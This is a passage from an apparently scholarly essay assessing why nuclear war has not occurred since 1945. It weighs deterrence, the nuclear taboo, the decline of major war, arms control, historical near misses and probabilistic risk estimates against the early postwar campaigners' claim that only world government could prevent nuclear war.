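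Nuclear weapons have also failed to deter many smaller attacks. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul 1995) lists five cases in which non-nuclear states took the offensive against nuclear ones. China attacked American troops in Korea, North Vietnam fought the United States, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina invaded the British Falkland Islands in 1982, and Iraq attacked Israel in 1991. Supporters of deterrence can reply that hardly any of these attacks threatened the nuclear state's existence. The 1973 war is the hardest case for them. Jervis notes that Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights and that Israel had no reason to be confident Syria would stop there.

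The attackers must have expected their opponents not to use the bomb. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain that expectation, because the attackers had no nuclear weapons.

### Restraint during the American monopoly

Mutual nuclear deterrence cannot explain the years before August 1949 either, since only the United States had the bomb. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) extends this problem to roughly the first ten years after the war, because the American lead remained overwhelming after the first Soviet test.

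No nuclear war followed partly because the United States had very few bombs at first. Its stockpile had grown well past a hundred by 1949, so scarcity explains restraint in the first years after the war better than at the end of the decade.

The Soviet army was a different kind of deterrent. When some Americans proposed a preventive atomic war, General Omar Bradley and others answered that Soviet forces could still invade Western Europe, and that the United States would then face an "extended, bloody and horrible" struggle like the one it had just finished. The political scientist John Mueller, who reports this exchange, argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War was in some ways more frightening at the time than the prospect of atomic bombing. Jervis, who rejects most of Mueller's argument, agrees that the United States was afraid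 to try to liberate Eastern Europe even while it was the only country with atomic bombs.

Truman's attitude also mattered. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Tannenwald finds that Truman showed little enthusiasm for building up nuclear forces over the next few years, and that American planning for atomic war lagged as a result. His reluctance may therefore have caused some of the scarcity of bombs, although technical trouble at the plutonium reactors also slowed production.

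Truman also had no war in which to use the bomb. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49 came closest to causing one, and the United States and Britain got around it by flying in food and coal. Truman later believed that a nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Mueller cites a study by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, which found that nobody had communicated such a threat very well and that the Iranian government's own manoeuvres mattered more. Craig thinks the American nuclear monopoly had effects, since the Soviet Union had to back down repeatedly in those years, but he agrees that the United States did not actively seek to dominate the world.

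The campaigners mostly worried about what would happen after the monopoly ended, so these four years do not test their main prediction. They do count against Russell's view that force might be needed to create a world authority while there was still time. The United States did not use its advantage to issue the ultimatum he wanted, and no atomic war followed when it lost that advantage.

### A norm against using the bomb

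Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, helped prevent later use. The taboo is different from non-use itself, since a state might not use its bombs for fifty years only because it had no good targets.

To separate the norm from fear of retaliation, she chose four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without facing nuclear retaliation. She looked at what officials said to each other in private. If only practical considerations had mattered, the officials should have discussed targets, supplies of bombs and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, some of them should have called nuclear use wrong, or complained that other people's belief that it was wrong limited what they could do. She also asked whether supporters or opponents of using the bomb had to justify themselves.

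In 1945, most officials who knew about the bomb assumed that the United States would use it when it was ready, so those who opposed using it on Japan had to make the case against it. Stimson later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon, and 80 per cent of Americans approved of its use afterwards.

Five years later the attitude had changed. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in November 1950 and threatened to defeat the American-led forces, Truman's advisers discussed using atomic bombs but did not recommend it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile was too small and good targets too few. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster" in world opinion, even where ordinary bombs could do the same damage. At one point the air force dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a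 dam on the Yalu River and barely scratched it. The head of the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, but Truman refused to use one.

Tannenwald's best evidence comes from Truman's successor, Eisenhower, who disliked the norm and wanted to treat the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted at the same meeting that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time, and complained that it was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use. Neither man had reason to invent a restriction he wanted to remove, and they were talking to their own advisers, so they were not bluffing an enemy.

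By the Vietnam War the norm had become strong enough to discourage officials from even studying the use of nuclear weapons. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, tried to interest the government in small nuclear weapons for the war. He found that State Department planners objected to any nuclear explosion, even one that would have affected the target only as a conventional bomb would. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington quickly shut it down for fear of leaks. Richard Nixon had fewer scruples, and in 1969 his staff prepared a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear weapons, but he cancelled it after large public protests.

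The fourth case is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its troops in the desert were a suitable target for small ones. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

Sceptics can point to a practical reason for restraint in every case after Japan. Bombs were scarce in 1950, during the Korean War, an attack on North Vietnam might have brought China into the war, and conventional forces were enough to defeat Iraq. Tannenwald replies that the norm helped create some of these reasons. The United States had good conventional alternatives in 1991 partly because it had spent decades trying to rely less on nuclear weapons. In Korea, officers' judgements about whether there were good targets for the bomb usually matched their views on whether to use it.

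This reply is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, because almost any practical obstacle might be an effect of the norm. Her main claim is more modest, that the taboo made nuclear use less likely and is needed to explain the overall pattern, without claiming that it was the only cause or even the main one. The records of 1953 support this, but they also show the limits of the norm. That May, Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China with atomic weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody found out whether the norm would have stopped Eisenhower from carrying out the plan.

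The norm probably explains less of the peace between the two superpowers. Dean Rusk, secretary of state for much of the Vietnam War, found nuclear weapons abhorrent but still made a possible exception for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. The norm may also be weaker in other countries. In *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, Tannenwald (2021) judges it weak in Pakistan and at risk in India. And some of what looks like morality may be self-interest. In a later article, Tannenwald describes a rival view in which states find it rational to have a convention against weapons nobody can defend against.

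### Whether major war was already dying out

Both explanations so far assume that there was a war to prevent. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* calls this assumption a "grand counterfactual", meaning that nuclear strategists imagine a third world war that would have happened without the bomb and then credit the bomb with preventing it.

Mueller made the fullest argument for this view. He thinks four things would have prevented another world war even if nobody had split the atom:

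- The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and those who remembered it did not want another.
- The United States and the Soviet Union had both won, and each dominated its own part of the world.
- Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest.
- Both governments believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a large one.

He compares nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to jumping from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both.

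Mueller supports this with the American record in the Second World War. The United States supplied the Soviet Union with more than 400,000 trucks while fighting Germany and Japan, and by the end of 1943 was producing so many munitions that it closed some plants. Stalin knew this, and even if his army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing again and wearing it down over several years. Mueller also notes that Stalin accepted an attack on South Korea in 1950 despite the American lead in atomic bombs, and that the Soviet Union tried nothing similar after the United States fought back with conventional weapons.

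His longer argument is that rich countries had been giving up war for centuries. The Netherlands stopped competing as a great power in 1713, and Sweden in 1721. Before 1914 many educated Europeans still considered war natural and even good for people, but the First World War left most of them horrified by it. After 1945 the 48 richest countries fought almost no wars among themselves, and old enemies such as France and Germany stopped preparing to fight each other.

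Jervis accepts that the superpowers had little to gain from war but thinks nuclear weapons changed what they had to lose. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, and many later prospered. The winners could reasonably feel that fighting had been better than giving in. In a nuclear war both sides might lose nearly everything within hours, with no time to negotiate as the losses mounted. Without nuclear weapons, a government might persuade itself that it could win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Jervis adds that even satisfied states can end up fighting when the steps each takes for its own security frighten the other.

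Mueller allows that nuclear weapons might help if another Hitler took power or an unusually severe crisis broke out in Central Europe, and calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". But the campaigners of 1945 were also worried about unlikely events, because over a long enough period one of them becomes likely. Mueller himself thinks that after the First World War almost nobody in Europe except Hitler was willing to risk another total war, yet one such leader was enough to start it.

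The peace among rich countries is also weaker evidence for Mueller's account than it looks, because many of them were American allies or under Soviet control, and the nuclear standoff may have helped keep them from fighting. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a large European state will still fight a long war for territory. Mueller's account explains well why neither superpower was eager for war, but it is less convincing as evidence that they would have avoided one through forty years of crises if they had risked only another conventional war like the Second World War.

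### What the partial agreements did

Although the talks of 1946 failed, governments later agreed on many smaller measures, which did quite different things. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes these measures as an alternative experiment in world order, which ran alongside the build-up of weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It owns none of the plants it inspects. Barnard and colleagues judged such inspection inadequate in 1946, and Iraq partly proved them right in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites.

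The hotline of June 1963 was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban crisis the previous autumn, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The link made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit any weapons. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the signatories went on testing underground, and the treaty did not limit the size of their arsenals.

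The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, counted seven after 35 years of the nuclear age, and there are nine today. The treaty probably helped limit the number, but American promises to defend allies also reduced the demand for bombs, and Tannenwald points out that Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea of acquiring them without any such promise.

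American and Soviet treaties limited the two largest arsenals. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, though both then put more warheads on each missile. A treaty signed that year also strictly limited missile defences, which left both countries' cities exposed so that each could be confident it could retaliate. A 1987 treaty eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a 1991 treaty cut each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

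Set against the American proposals of 1946, these measures look modest:

| Proposal of 1946 | What later agreements provided |
|---|---|
| An international authority owns or manages the uranium mines and dangerous plants | States and companies own them, and international inspectors check many of them |
| No country has atomic bombs | Five countries may keep theirs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four others have them outside it |
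| A national enrichment plant is illegal, and so a clear warning | Countries may enrich uranium if they accept inspection |
| No country can veto punishment for a violation | The five recognized nuclear powers can all veto action by the Security Council |
| Inspectors work inside the great powers' territory | American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the treaties of 1987 and 1991 |

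Only the last proposal came close to being met, and that took more than forty years. Meanwhile, satellites had reduced the need for the inspectors whom Stalin had refused to admit. The agreements of 1972 relied on satellites to count launchers, so the Soviet Union did not have to let inspectors in.

Craig complains that the nuclear powers have used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to deny smaller states the bomb while ignoring their own duty to disarm. That is a little too harsh, since the world's stockpile has fallen from more than 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000. But none of the five nuclear states the treaty recognizes has given up its weapons, and each has kept enough to deter an attack.

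### Substitutes, and a danger that may not have existed

Deterrence is the clearest example of a substitute for world government. The campaigners wanted a stronger force above the great powers to stop them from fighting, whereas deterrence gave each power a reason not to fight while it stayed sovereign. Someone who credits deterrence can accept almost everything the campaigners said about the danger and still think they were wrong that only an authority above states could contain it.

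The taboo is a narrower substitute for world government. It discouraged states from using the bomb, as a law might have, without a court or a police force, but it did not stop them from building bombs or fighting other kinds of war. The campaigners may even have helped to create the taboo, and so made the nuclear war they predicted less likely. Tannenwald traces much of its growth to peace and antinuclear movements, and the scientists of 1945 were among the first to tell the public that the bomb was unlike other weapons.

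Arms control treaties did part of what international control was meant to do, mainly by slowing the spread of weapons and making the superpowers' forces more predictable. They could hardly have prevented war alone, because they left two governments with thousands of warheads and no authority above them. Deudney groups arms control with deterrence in what he calls the reform school, whose members try to make relations between sovereign states safer without replacing the states.

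Mueller argues that the great powers had already lost interest in fighting each other. If so, neither world government nor any substitute for it was necessary. He rejects the campaigners' premise that armed sovereign states eventually fight, at least when those states are rich and satisfied.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for disarmament. If Mueller is right, the nuclear powers could give up their weapons without making a major war much more likely. If deterrence kept the peace, they would first need another way to prevent such a war.

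## How much of the outcome was luck

Explanations based on deterrence, the norm against nuclear use and a declining interest in war all attribute the peace to how governments think. Some scholars believe luck also contributed. They point to near misses, which are crises, accidents or false alarms that could plausibly have led to nuclear use. They think some of these ended well because of things no government controlled, such as who happened to be on duty. Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded from declassified documents, testimony and interviews that "the world has, indeed, been lucky".

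### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The crews did not know about the nuclear torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, described what followed in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, published in translation by the National Security Archive, a private research group. The batteries were nearly flat, most compartments were at 45–50°C, and officers were fainting from the bad air. After about four hours, an unusually strong explosion convinced the crew that they were finished. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting, "Maybe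 the war has already started up there". He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft were flying low over it with searchlights and firing their cannon, and Savitsky thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

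Arkhipov spoke about the episode in public only once, in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 shells, and said that a commander might instinctively have dived and assumed he was at war. But he did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident.

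The National Security Archive reads Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation, which is reasonable because he was defending the navy's reputation and had no motive to hint at a danger that had not existed. The details are much less certain. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower, and their accounts disagree about whether the submarine was submerged when Savitsky gave the order. Orlov mentions only a consultation, and Ketov describes Arkhipov calming the captain, whereas in a popular version three officers had to agree and Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against launching.

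Nobody knows what would have happened if the torpedo had sunk an American ship. Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond, and then Khrushchev would have too, and either might have chosen not to escalate. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, thinks a chain of unintended events at sea could have led to global nuclear war. She also finds that bad communications and failing equipment may more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using their nuclear torpedoes.

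### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The airborne command post, from which the president was supposed to direct a war, took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, satellites had not confirmed any missiles six minutes after the alarm, and leaders decided against retaliation. The official report, which the National Security Archive has published, traced the alarm to a test scenario someone had accidentally fed into the live warning system.

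In the best-known version of this story, a telephone call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to ring the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* links the call to the November alarm, but that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, so the hour doesn't fit. The call may have come on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made the screens show missiles during the night. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, listened to the emergency conference call that night and described it as "eerie". After three incidents in May and June, the Secretary of Defense told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

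The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Its new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles, but the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report an error. He later said that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits Petrov with averting "a panicked retaliation" by breaking protocol and not informing his superiors. In interviews, Petrov said he did inform them, but told them the alarm was false.

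Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to order retaliation, and Soviet ground radars would have shown nothing. The Russian government said in 2006 that neither country would have launched on an alert from a single warning system. It had an interest in saying so, but American procedure in 1979 worked the same way. Still, the Soviet leadership would have had only minutes to decide, less than a month after its own air force had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov probably removed one step on the way to a nuclear war, but the claim that he prevented one assumes that all the later checks would have failed.

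### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders suspected it was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, received warnings that Soviet forces had gone on high alert and chose not to respond in kind. His decision may have prevented an accidental war, according to The Conversation. In a secret 1990 review, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

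Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account, which depends on Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles finds that the programme was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Sources also differ on the timing of events. The Conversation says the scare lasted ten days, but Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) uses an American air force report to correct a scholar who had dated the exercise to 2–11 November.

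Able Archer is the least convincing of these near misses. Soviet forces could raise their alert as a precaution without their leaders expecting an attack, and Miles gives good reasons to doubt that the leaders expected one. B-59 is the most worrying, because a frightened captain out of contact with Moscow had a nuclear weapon on board. In 1979 and 1983, several other people and machines stood between each false signal and a launch.

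### Luck or working safeguards

To judge how much an outcome depended on chance, historians often change one detail and ask what would probably have followed. *Facing Nuclear War*, a chapter by Lebow and the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2023), argues that this method shows the risk of unintended and runaway escalation was higher than most people assume. For example, the chief of staff aboard B-59 could have sailed in any of the four boats. If he had been on another one, Savitsky might have had nobody of similar standing to calm him.

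A weakness of the method is that the historian chooses which detail to change. B-59 had bad luck as well as good, and a fair test would vary both. If its radio had reached Moscow, or if the Americans had signaled with fewer explosives, Savitsky would have had less reason to think the war had started.

Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck, while scholars have mostly ignored it. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed its outcome to "plain dumb luck". *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. If leaders are not always afraid, deterrence can't explain every crisis that ended peacefully.

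Scott Sagan worried more about the organizations that handle the weapons than about leaders. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in a complicated and tightly connected system, small failures combine in ways the designers did not foresee and spread before anyone can stop them. Adding safeguards makes the system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. On 25 October 1962, for instance, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, possibly a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang. Pilots there ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

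Sagan also thought organizations learn less from such accidents than they should, because the people responsible have reasons to hide them. The B-59 incident supports this view. The submarine commanders tried to keep it quiet for almost forty years, so their government could hardly have used it to write better rules for nuclear torpedoes.

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the best-known close calls and concluded that prudent leaders and effective procedures, rather than luck, had prevented nuclear use. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?*, an essay against nuclear alarmism, that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the missile crisis. The 1979 alarm supports this view fairly well, because within minutes officers had checked the warning against the satellites, as they were supposed to, and found no missiles.

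A count of near misses will not settle the disagreement. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. If each had independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the world would have got through all 60 only about one time in twenty. With a 1 per cent chance each, it would have got through them a little more than half the time. A longer list shows that dangerous situations arise often, but since none led to nuclear war, it also suggests that the average one was not very dangerous.

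The political scientist Andrew Bennett writes that the known cases are a biased and incomplete sample, partly because governments keep records secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk. Setting that limit would also require estimating how likely each incident was to go wrong, which is what Tertrais and Chatham House disagree about.

It is more useful to ask what stopped each incident. In 1979, it was a procedure designed for the purpose. In Ketov's account of B-59, a stairway that happened to be blocked helped. Arkhipov's and Petrov's decisions are harder to classify. Chatham House emphasizes that individuals have averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. But armed forces put trained officers in these positions partly to judge when something is wrong, so it is not simply luck when they judge well. The outcome was still lucky if the next officer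 on the roster would have decided differently.

### What 77 years without war can show

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, so by late 2026 there had been 77 years in which at least two hostile states had the bomb. If the annual chance of nuclear war, *h*, was constant and each year was independent of the others, the chance of no nuclear war in that time is (1 − *h*)⁷⁷.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in a century |
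|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |

Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the highest of these annual hazards. Someone who first thought 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour 1 per cent by about 1,500 to 1. Deudney writes that many people in the first years of the nuclear age expected a nuclear war very soon unless states created a new world order. If that meant an average wait of five years, the hazard would be 20 per cent a year, and the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be about one in 30 million.

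The evidence is much weaker at the bottom of the table. The same 77 years favour a risk of 0.5 per cent a year over 1 per cent by only about 1.5 to 1. It would take roughly 600 years without nuclear war to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Yet the difference matters, because a nuclear war within a century is more likely than not at 1 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent.

The hazard has certainly not been constant. The danger was greater in October 1962 than in most other months, and the number of nuclear powers has grown from two to nine. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the hazard was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in every other year, the chance of getting through all 77 years was about 62 per cent, the same as with a constant hazard of about 0.6 per cent a year. But over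 the next century, the constant hazard implies a 46 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 0.1 per cent a year implies about 10 per cent if nothing like the missile crisis happens again.

The years are probably not independent either, since people react to what has just happened. Kalanyos finds in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that leaders who have experienced nuclear luck can become more cautious. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline within a year of the missile crisis. Leaders who have never lived through such a crisis, on the other hand, might take more chances. In either case, past risk is an uncertain guide to what comes next.

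### Published estimates

In his 1985 article *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, described a world with two possible states, armed defence and global war. He assumed that the world could not recover from a global war fought with nuclear weapons. He did not estimate the risk, but like Einstein he concluded that any standing risk makes war certain in the end. He compared this to tossing a coin repeatedly and being shot the first time it comes up heads. The only way to survive is to stop tossing the coin, which for him meant that the world had to give up war altogether.

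His proof works for a constant hazard, but he was wrong to claim that it also holds if the hazard varies over time. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, it never reaches zero, but the chance of avoiding nuclear war forever is about 82 per cent. So avoiding nuclear war forever doesn't mathematically require abolishing war, although keeping the hazard falling forever would still be difficult.

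In a later paper, Hellman (2020) tried to estimate the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. He thought 10 per cent was "almost surely too high", given how long the world had already survived. He considered 0.1 per cent too low, because deterrence could then be expected to last about a thousand years, and settled on roughly 1 per cent. The record supports his rejection of 10 per cent but not of 0.1 per cent, since 77 years of peace is what one should expect at the lower figure. His reason for rejecting 0.1 per cent is therefore a judgement about governments.

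He had used a more detailed method in 2008. He judged that three events in about fifty years could have led to a superpower crisis, and that one of them did, causing the missile crisis. That gives about a 2 per cent chance of such a crisis each year. He then guessed that a crisis would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use would have the same chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the numbers gives between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year for this one route to war, a range that comes entirely from the two guesses.

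Hellman defends such calculations by arguing that probabilistic risk analysis has made other technologies safer, partly by revealing unforeseen kinds of failure. A rough diagram of how a war could start may be more useful for finding such failures than the final number.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied another route, a war between the United States and Russia that begins when one of them mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that would have to occur together to cause it. They treated false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, and estimated how often they happen, how often they coincide with a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Their estimates of the yearly probability of such a war varied widely,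 reaching about 7 per cent at the upper end. A constant risk of 7 per cent a year would have given the world less than a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without war, so that figure is implausible for the whole period, though it might still fit a particularly bad year.

In their later model, Baum and colleagues tried to include all the ways a nuclear war might start, including deliberate ones. They did not give a probability because they thought it would take more analysis than one paper could contain. Such a model covers wars that a model of a single route would miss, but it needs numbers for many events that have never happened.

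### Clauset's test of the long peace

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the history of war in general to ask whether the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful, or whether such a quiet period would sometimes occur by chance even if the world's tendency to war had not changed.

Clauset used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 to estimate how often wars begin and how deadly they are. He then had a computer generate many artificial histories in which neither tendency changed. Of the 24 wars in the deadliest quarter of the real record, 19 began by 1939, about one every six years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen. Quiet stretches like the one after 1940 were common in the artificial histories, and so were violent ones like 1914–1939. He calculated that the postwar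 pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

By a rough calculation, if large wars had come at random at the same average rate throughout the 181 years, we would expect about eight or nine in a 64-year period, and would see five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Few scientists would accept a result that likely to occur by chance as proof that the rate had changed.

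Clauset's result weakens the argument that the long peace by itself proves that deterrence works, or that Mueller was right that major war was dying out, but it does not show that either claim is wrong. Large wars are so rare that a real fall in their frequency could go undetected for a century, and Clauset says his finding does not count against the causes others have proposed. His data also include all kinds of wars between states, so a change that affected only nuclear powers would be harder to see. Records of what leaders said and feared are better evidence of such a change than the number of wars.

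### What survivors can observe

Observer selection is another problem with using past survival to estimate the hazard. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people looking back can see only histories in which someone survived. Pelopidas describes a related "survivability bias" in scholarship about nuclear weapons, but that bias does not depend on extinction, because a writer can underrate a disaster that did not happen even if many people would have survived to write about it.

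*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, explains how survivors can underestimate the risk of natural disasters that could end the human species, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. In its simplest example, a disaster has probability *P* of happening in some period, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share in which the disaster took place is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this share is about 9 per cent, so survivors who trusted their own record would badly underestimate the danger. If *Q* is 90 per cent, the share is 47 per cent, close to the true 50 per cent.

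The same formula can show how strong the 77 years are as evidence if *Q* stands for the share of people left after a nuclear war. Each history then counts according to how many people remain to look back on it. Without this correction, the record favours a hazard of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by about 1,500 to 1. If a war would have killed two thirds of humanity, as Einstein expected in 1945, the ratio falls to about 800 to 1, which is still overwhelming. If only one person in a thousand would have survived, it falls to about 4 to 1. If nobody would have survived, the record cannot distinguish between the two hazards.

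Not every philosopher accepts that the correction is needed. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, 77 years without nuclear war are good evidence of a low hazard even if a war would have killed everyone. This disagreement matters little for wars in 1945–1950, when arsenals were far too small to kill most of humanity, but much more for later wars that might have left almost nobody alive.

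## Whether the claim was refuted or remains untested

Civilization has survived since 1945 without a world government or international control of atomic energy. Whether this refutes the claim depends largely on how long a period the campaigners had in mind. Ivan Oelrich, who introduced the 2007 reprint of *One World or None* for the Federation of American Scientists, called the book's title "quaintly anachronistic" and wrote that world government "is not necessary to address nuclear dangers". Some scholars disagree because they read the claim as one about lasting safety, and they consider eighty years without nuclear war poor evidence of that.

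Oelrich gave no argument for his verdict, which is narrower than it seems. He rejected world government but still wanted the programme of the federation's founders, including international control of existing weapons, followed by their destruction. He also thought the danger remained serious. In his view, American forces were still arranged for a first strike on Russian forces, which encouraged Russia to plan to launch as soon as its decaying warning system reported an attack.

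Oelrich also wrote that the world of 2007 looked more like the world of several nuclear powers described in *One World or None* in 1946 than the Cold War did. If he was right, the Cold War tested the book's claim under conditions the book had not predicted, perhaps easier ones.

### Morgenthau and Niebuhr change their minds

Hans Morgenthau was the leading American realist of the period. Realists hold that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them. In 1947 Morgenthau described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". Craig recounts that by 1960, after the arrival of hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, Morgenthau had decided that only a world state could reliably prevent nuclear war.

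His reason had to do with disarmament. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Without one, every country would know that others could hide weapons, so none would give up its own. But he saw no way to establish a world government, because the two superpowers would have had to create something stronger than either of them while they were still competing for power. The only shortcuts were for the United States to disarm alone or for the West to conquer the Soviet Union, and he rejected both. He recommended negotiation and arms control until the Cold War ended, and he never developed the idea of a world state in detail.

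Craig reports in an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), that Niebuhr also concluded around 1960 that a world state was logically necessary, and that he too could not say how to achieve one. Lewis-Jones (2025) writes more cautiously, in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, that the two men came to consider some form of world government the solution. Neither description contradicts Niebuhr's 1949 essay, where he argued mainly that nobody could create such a government.

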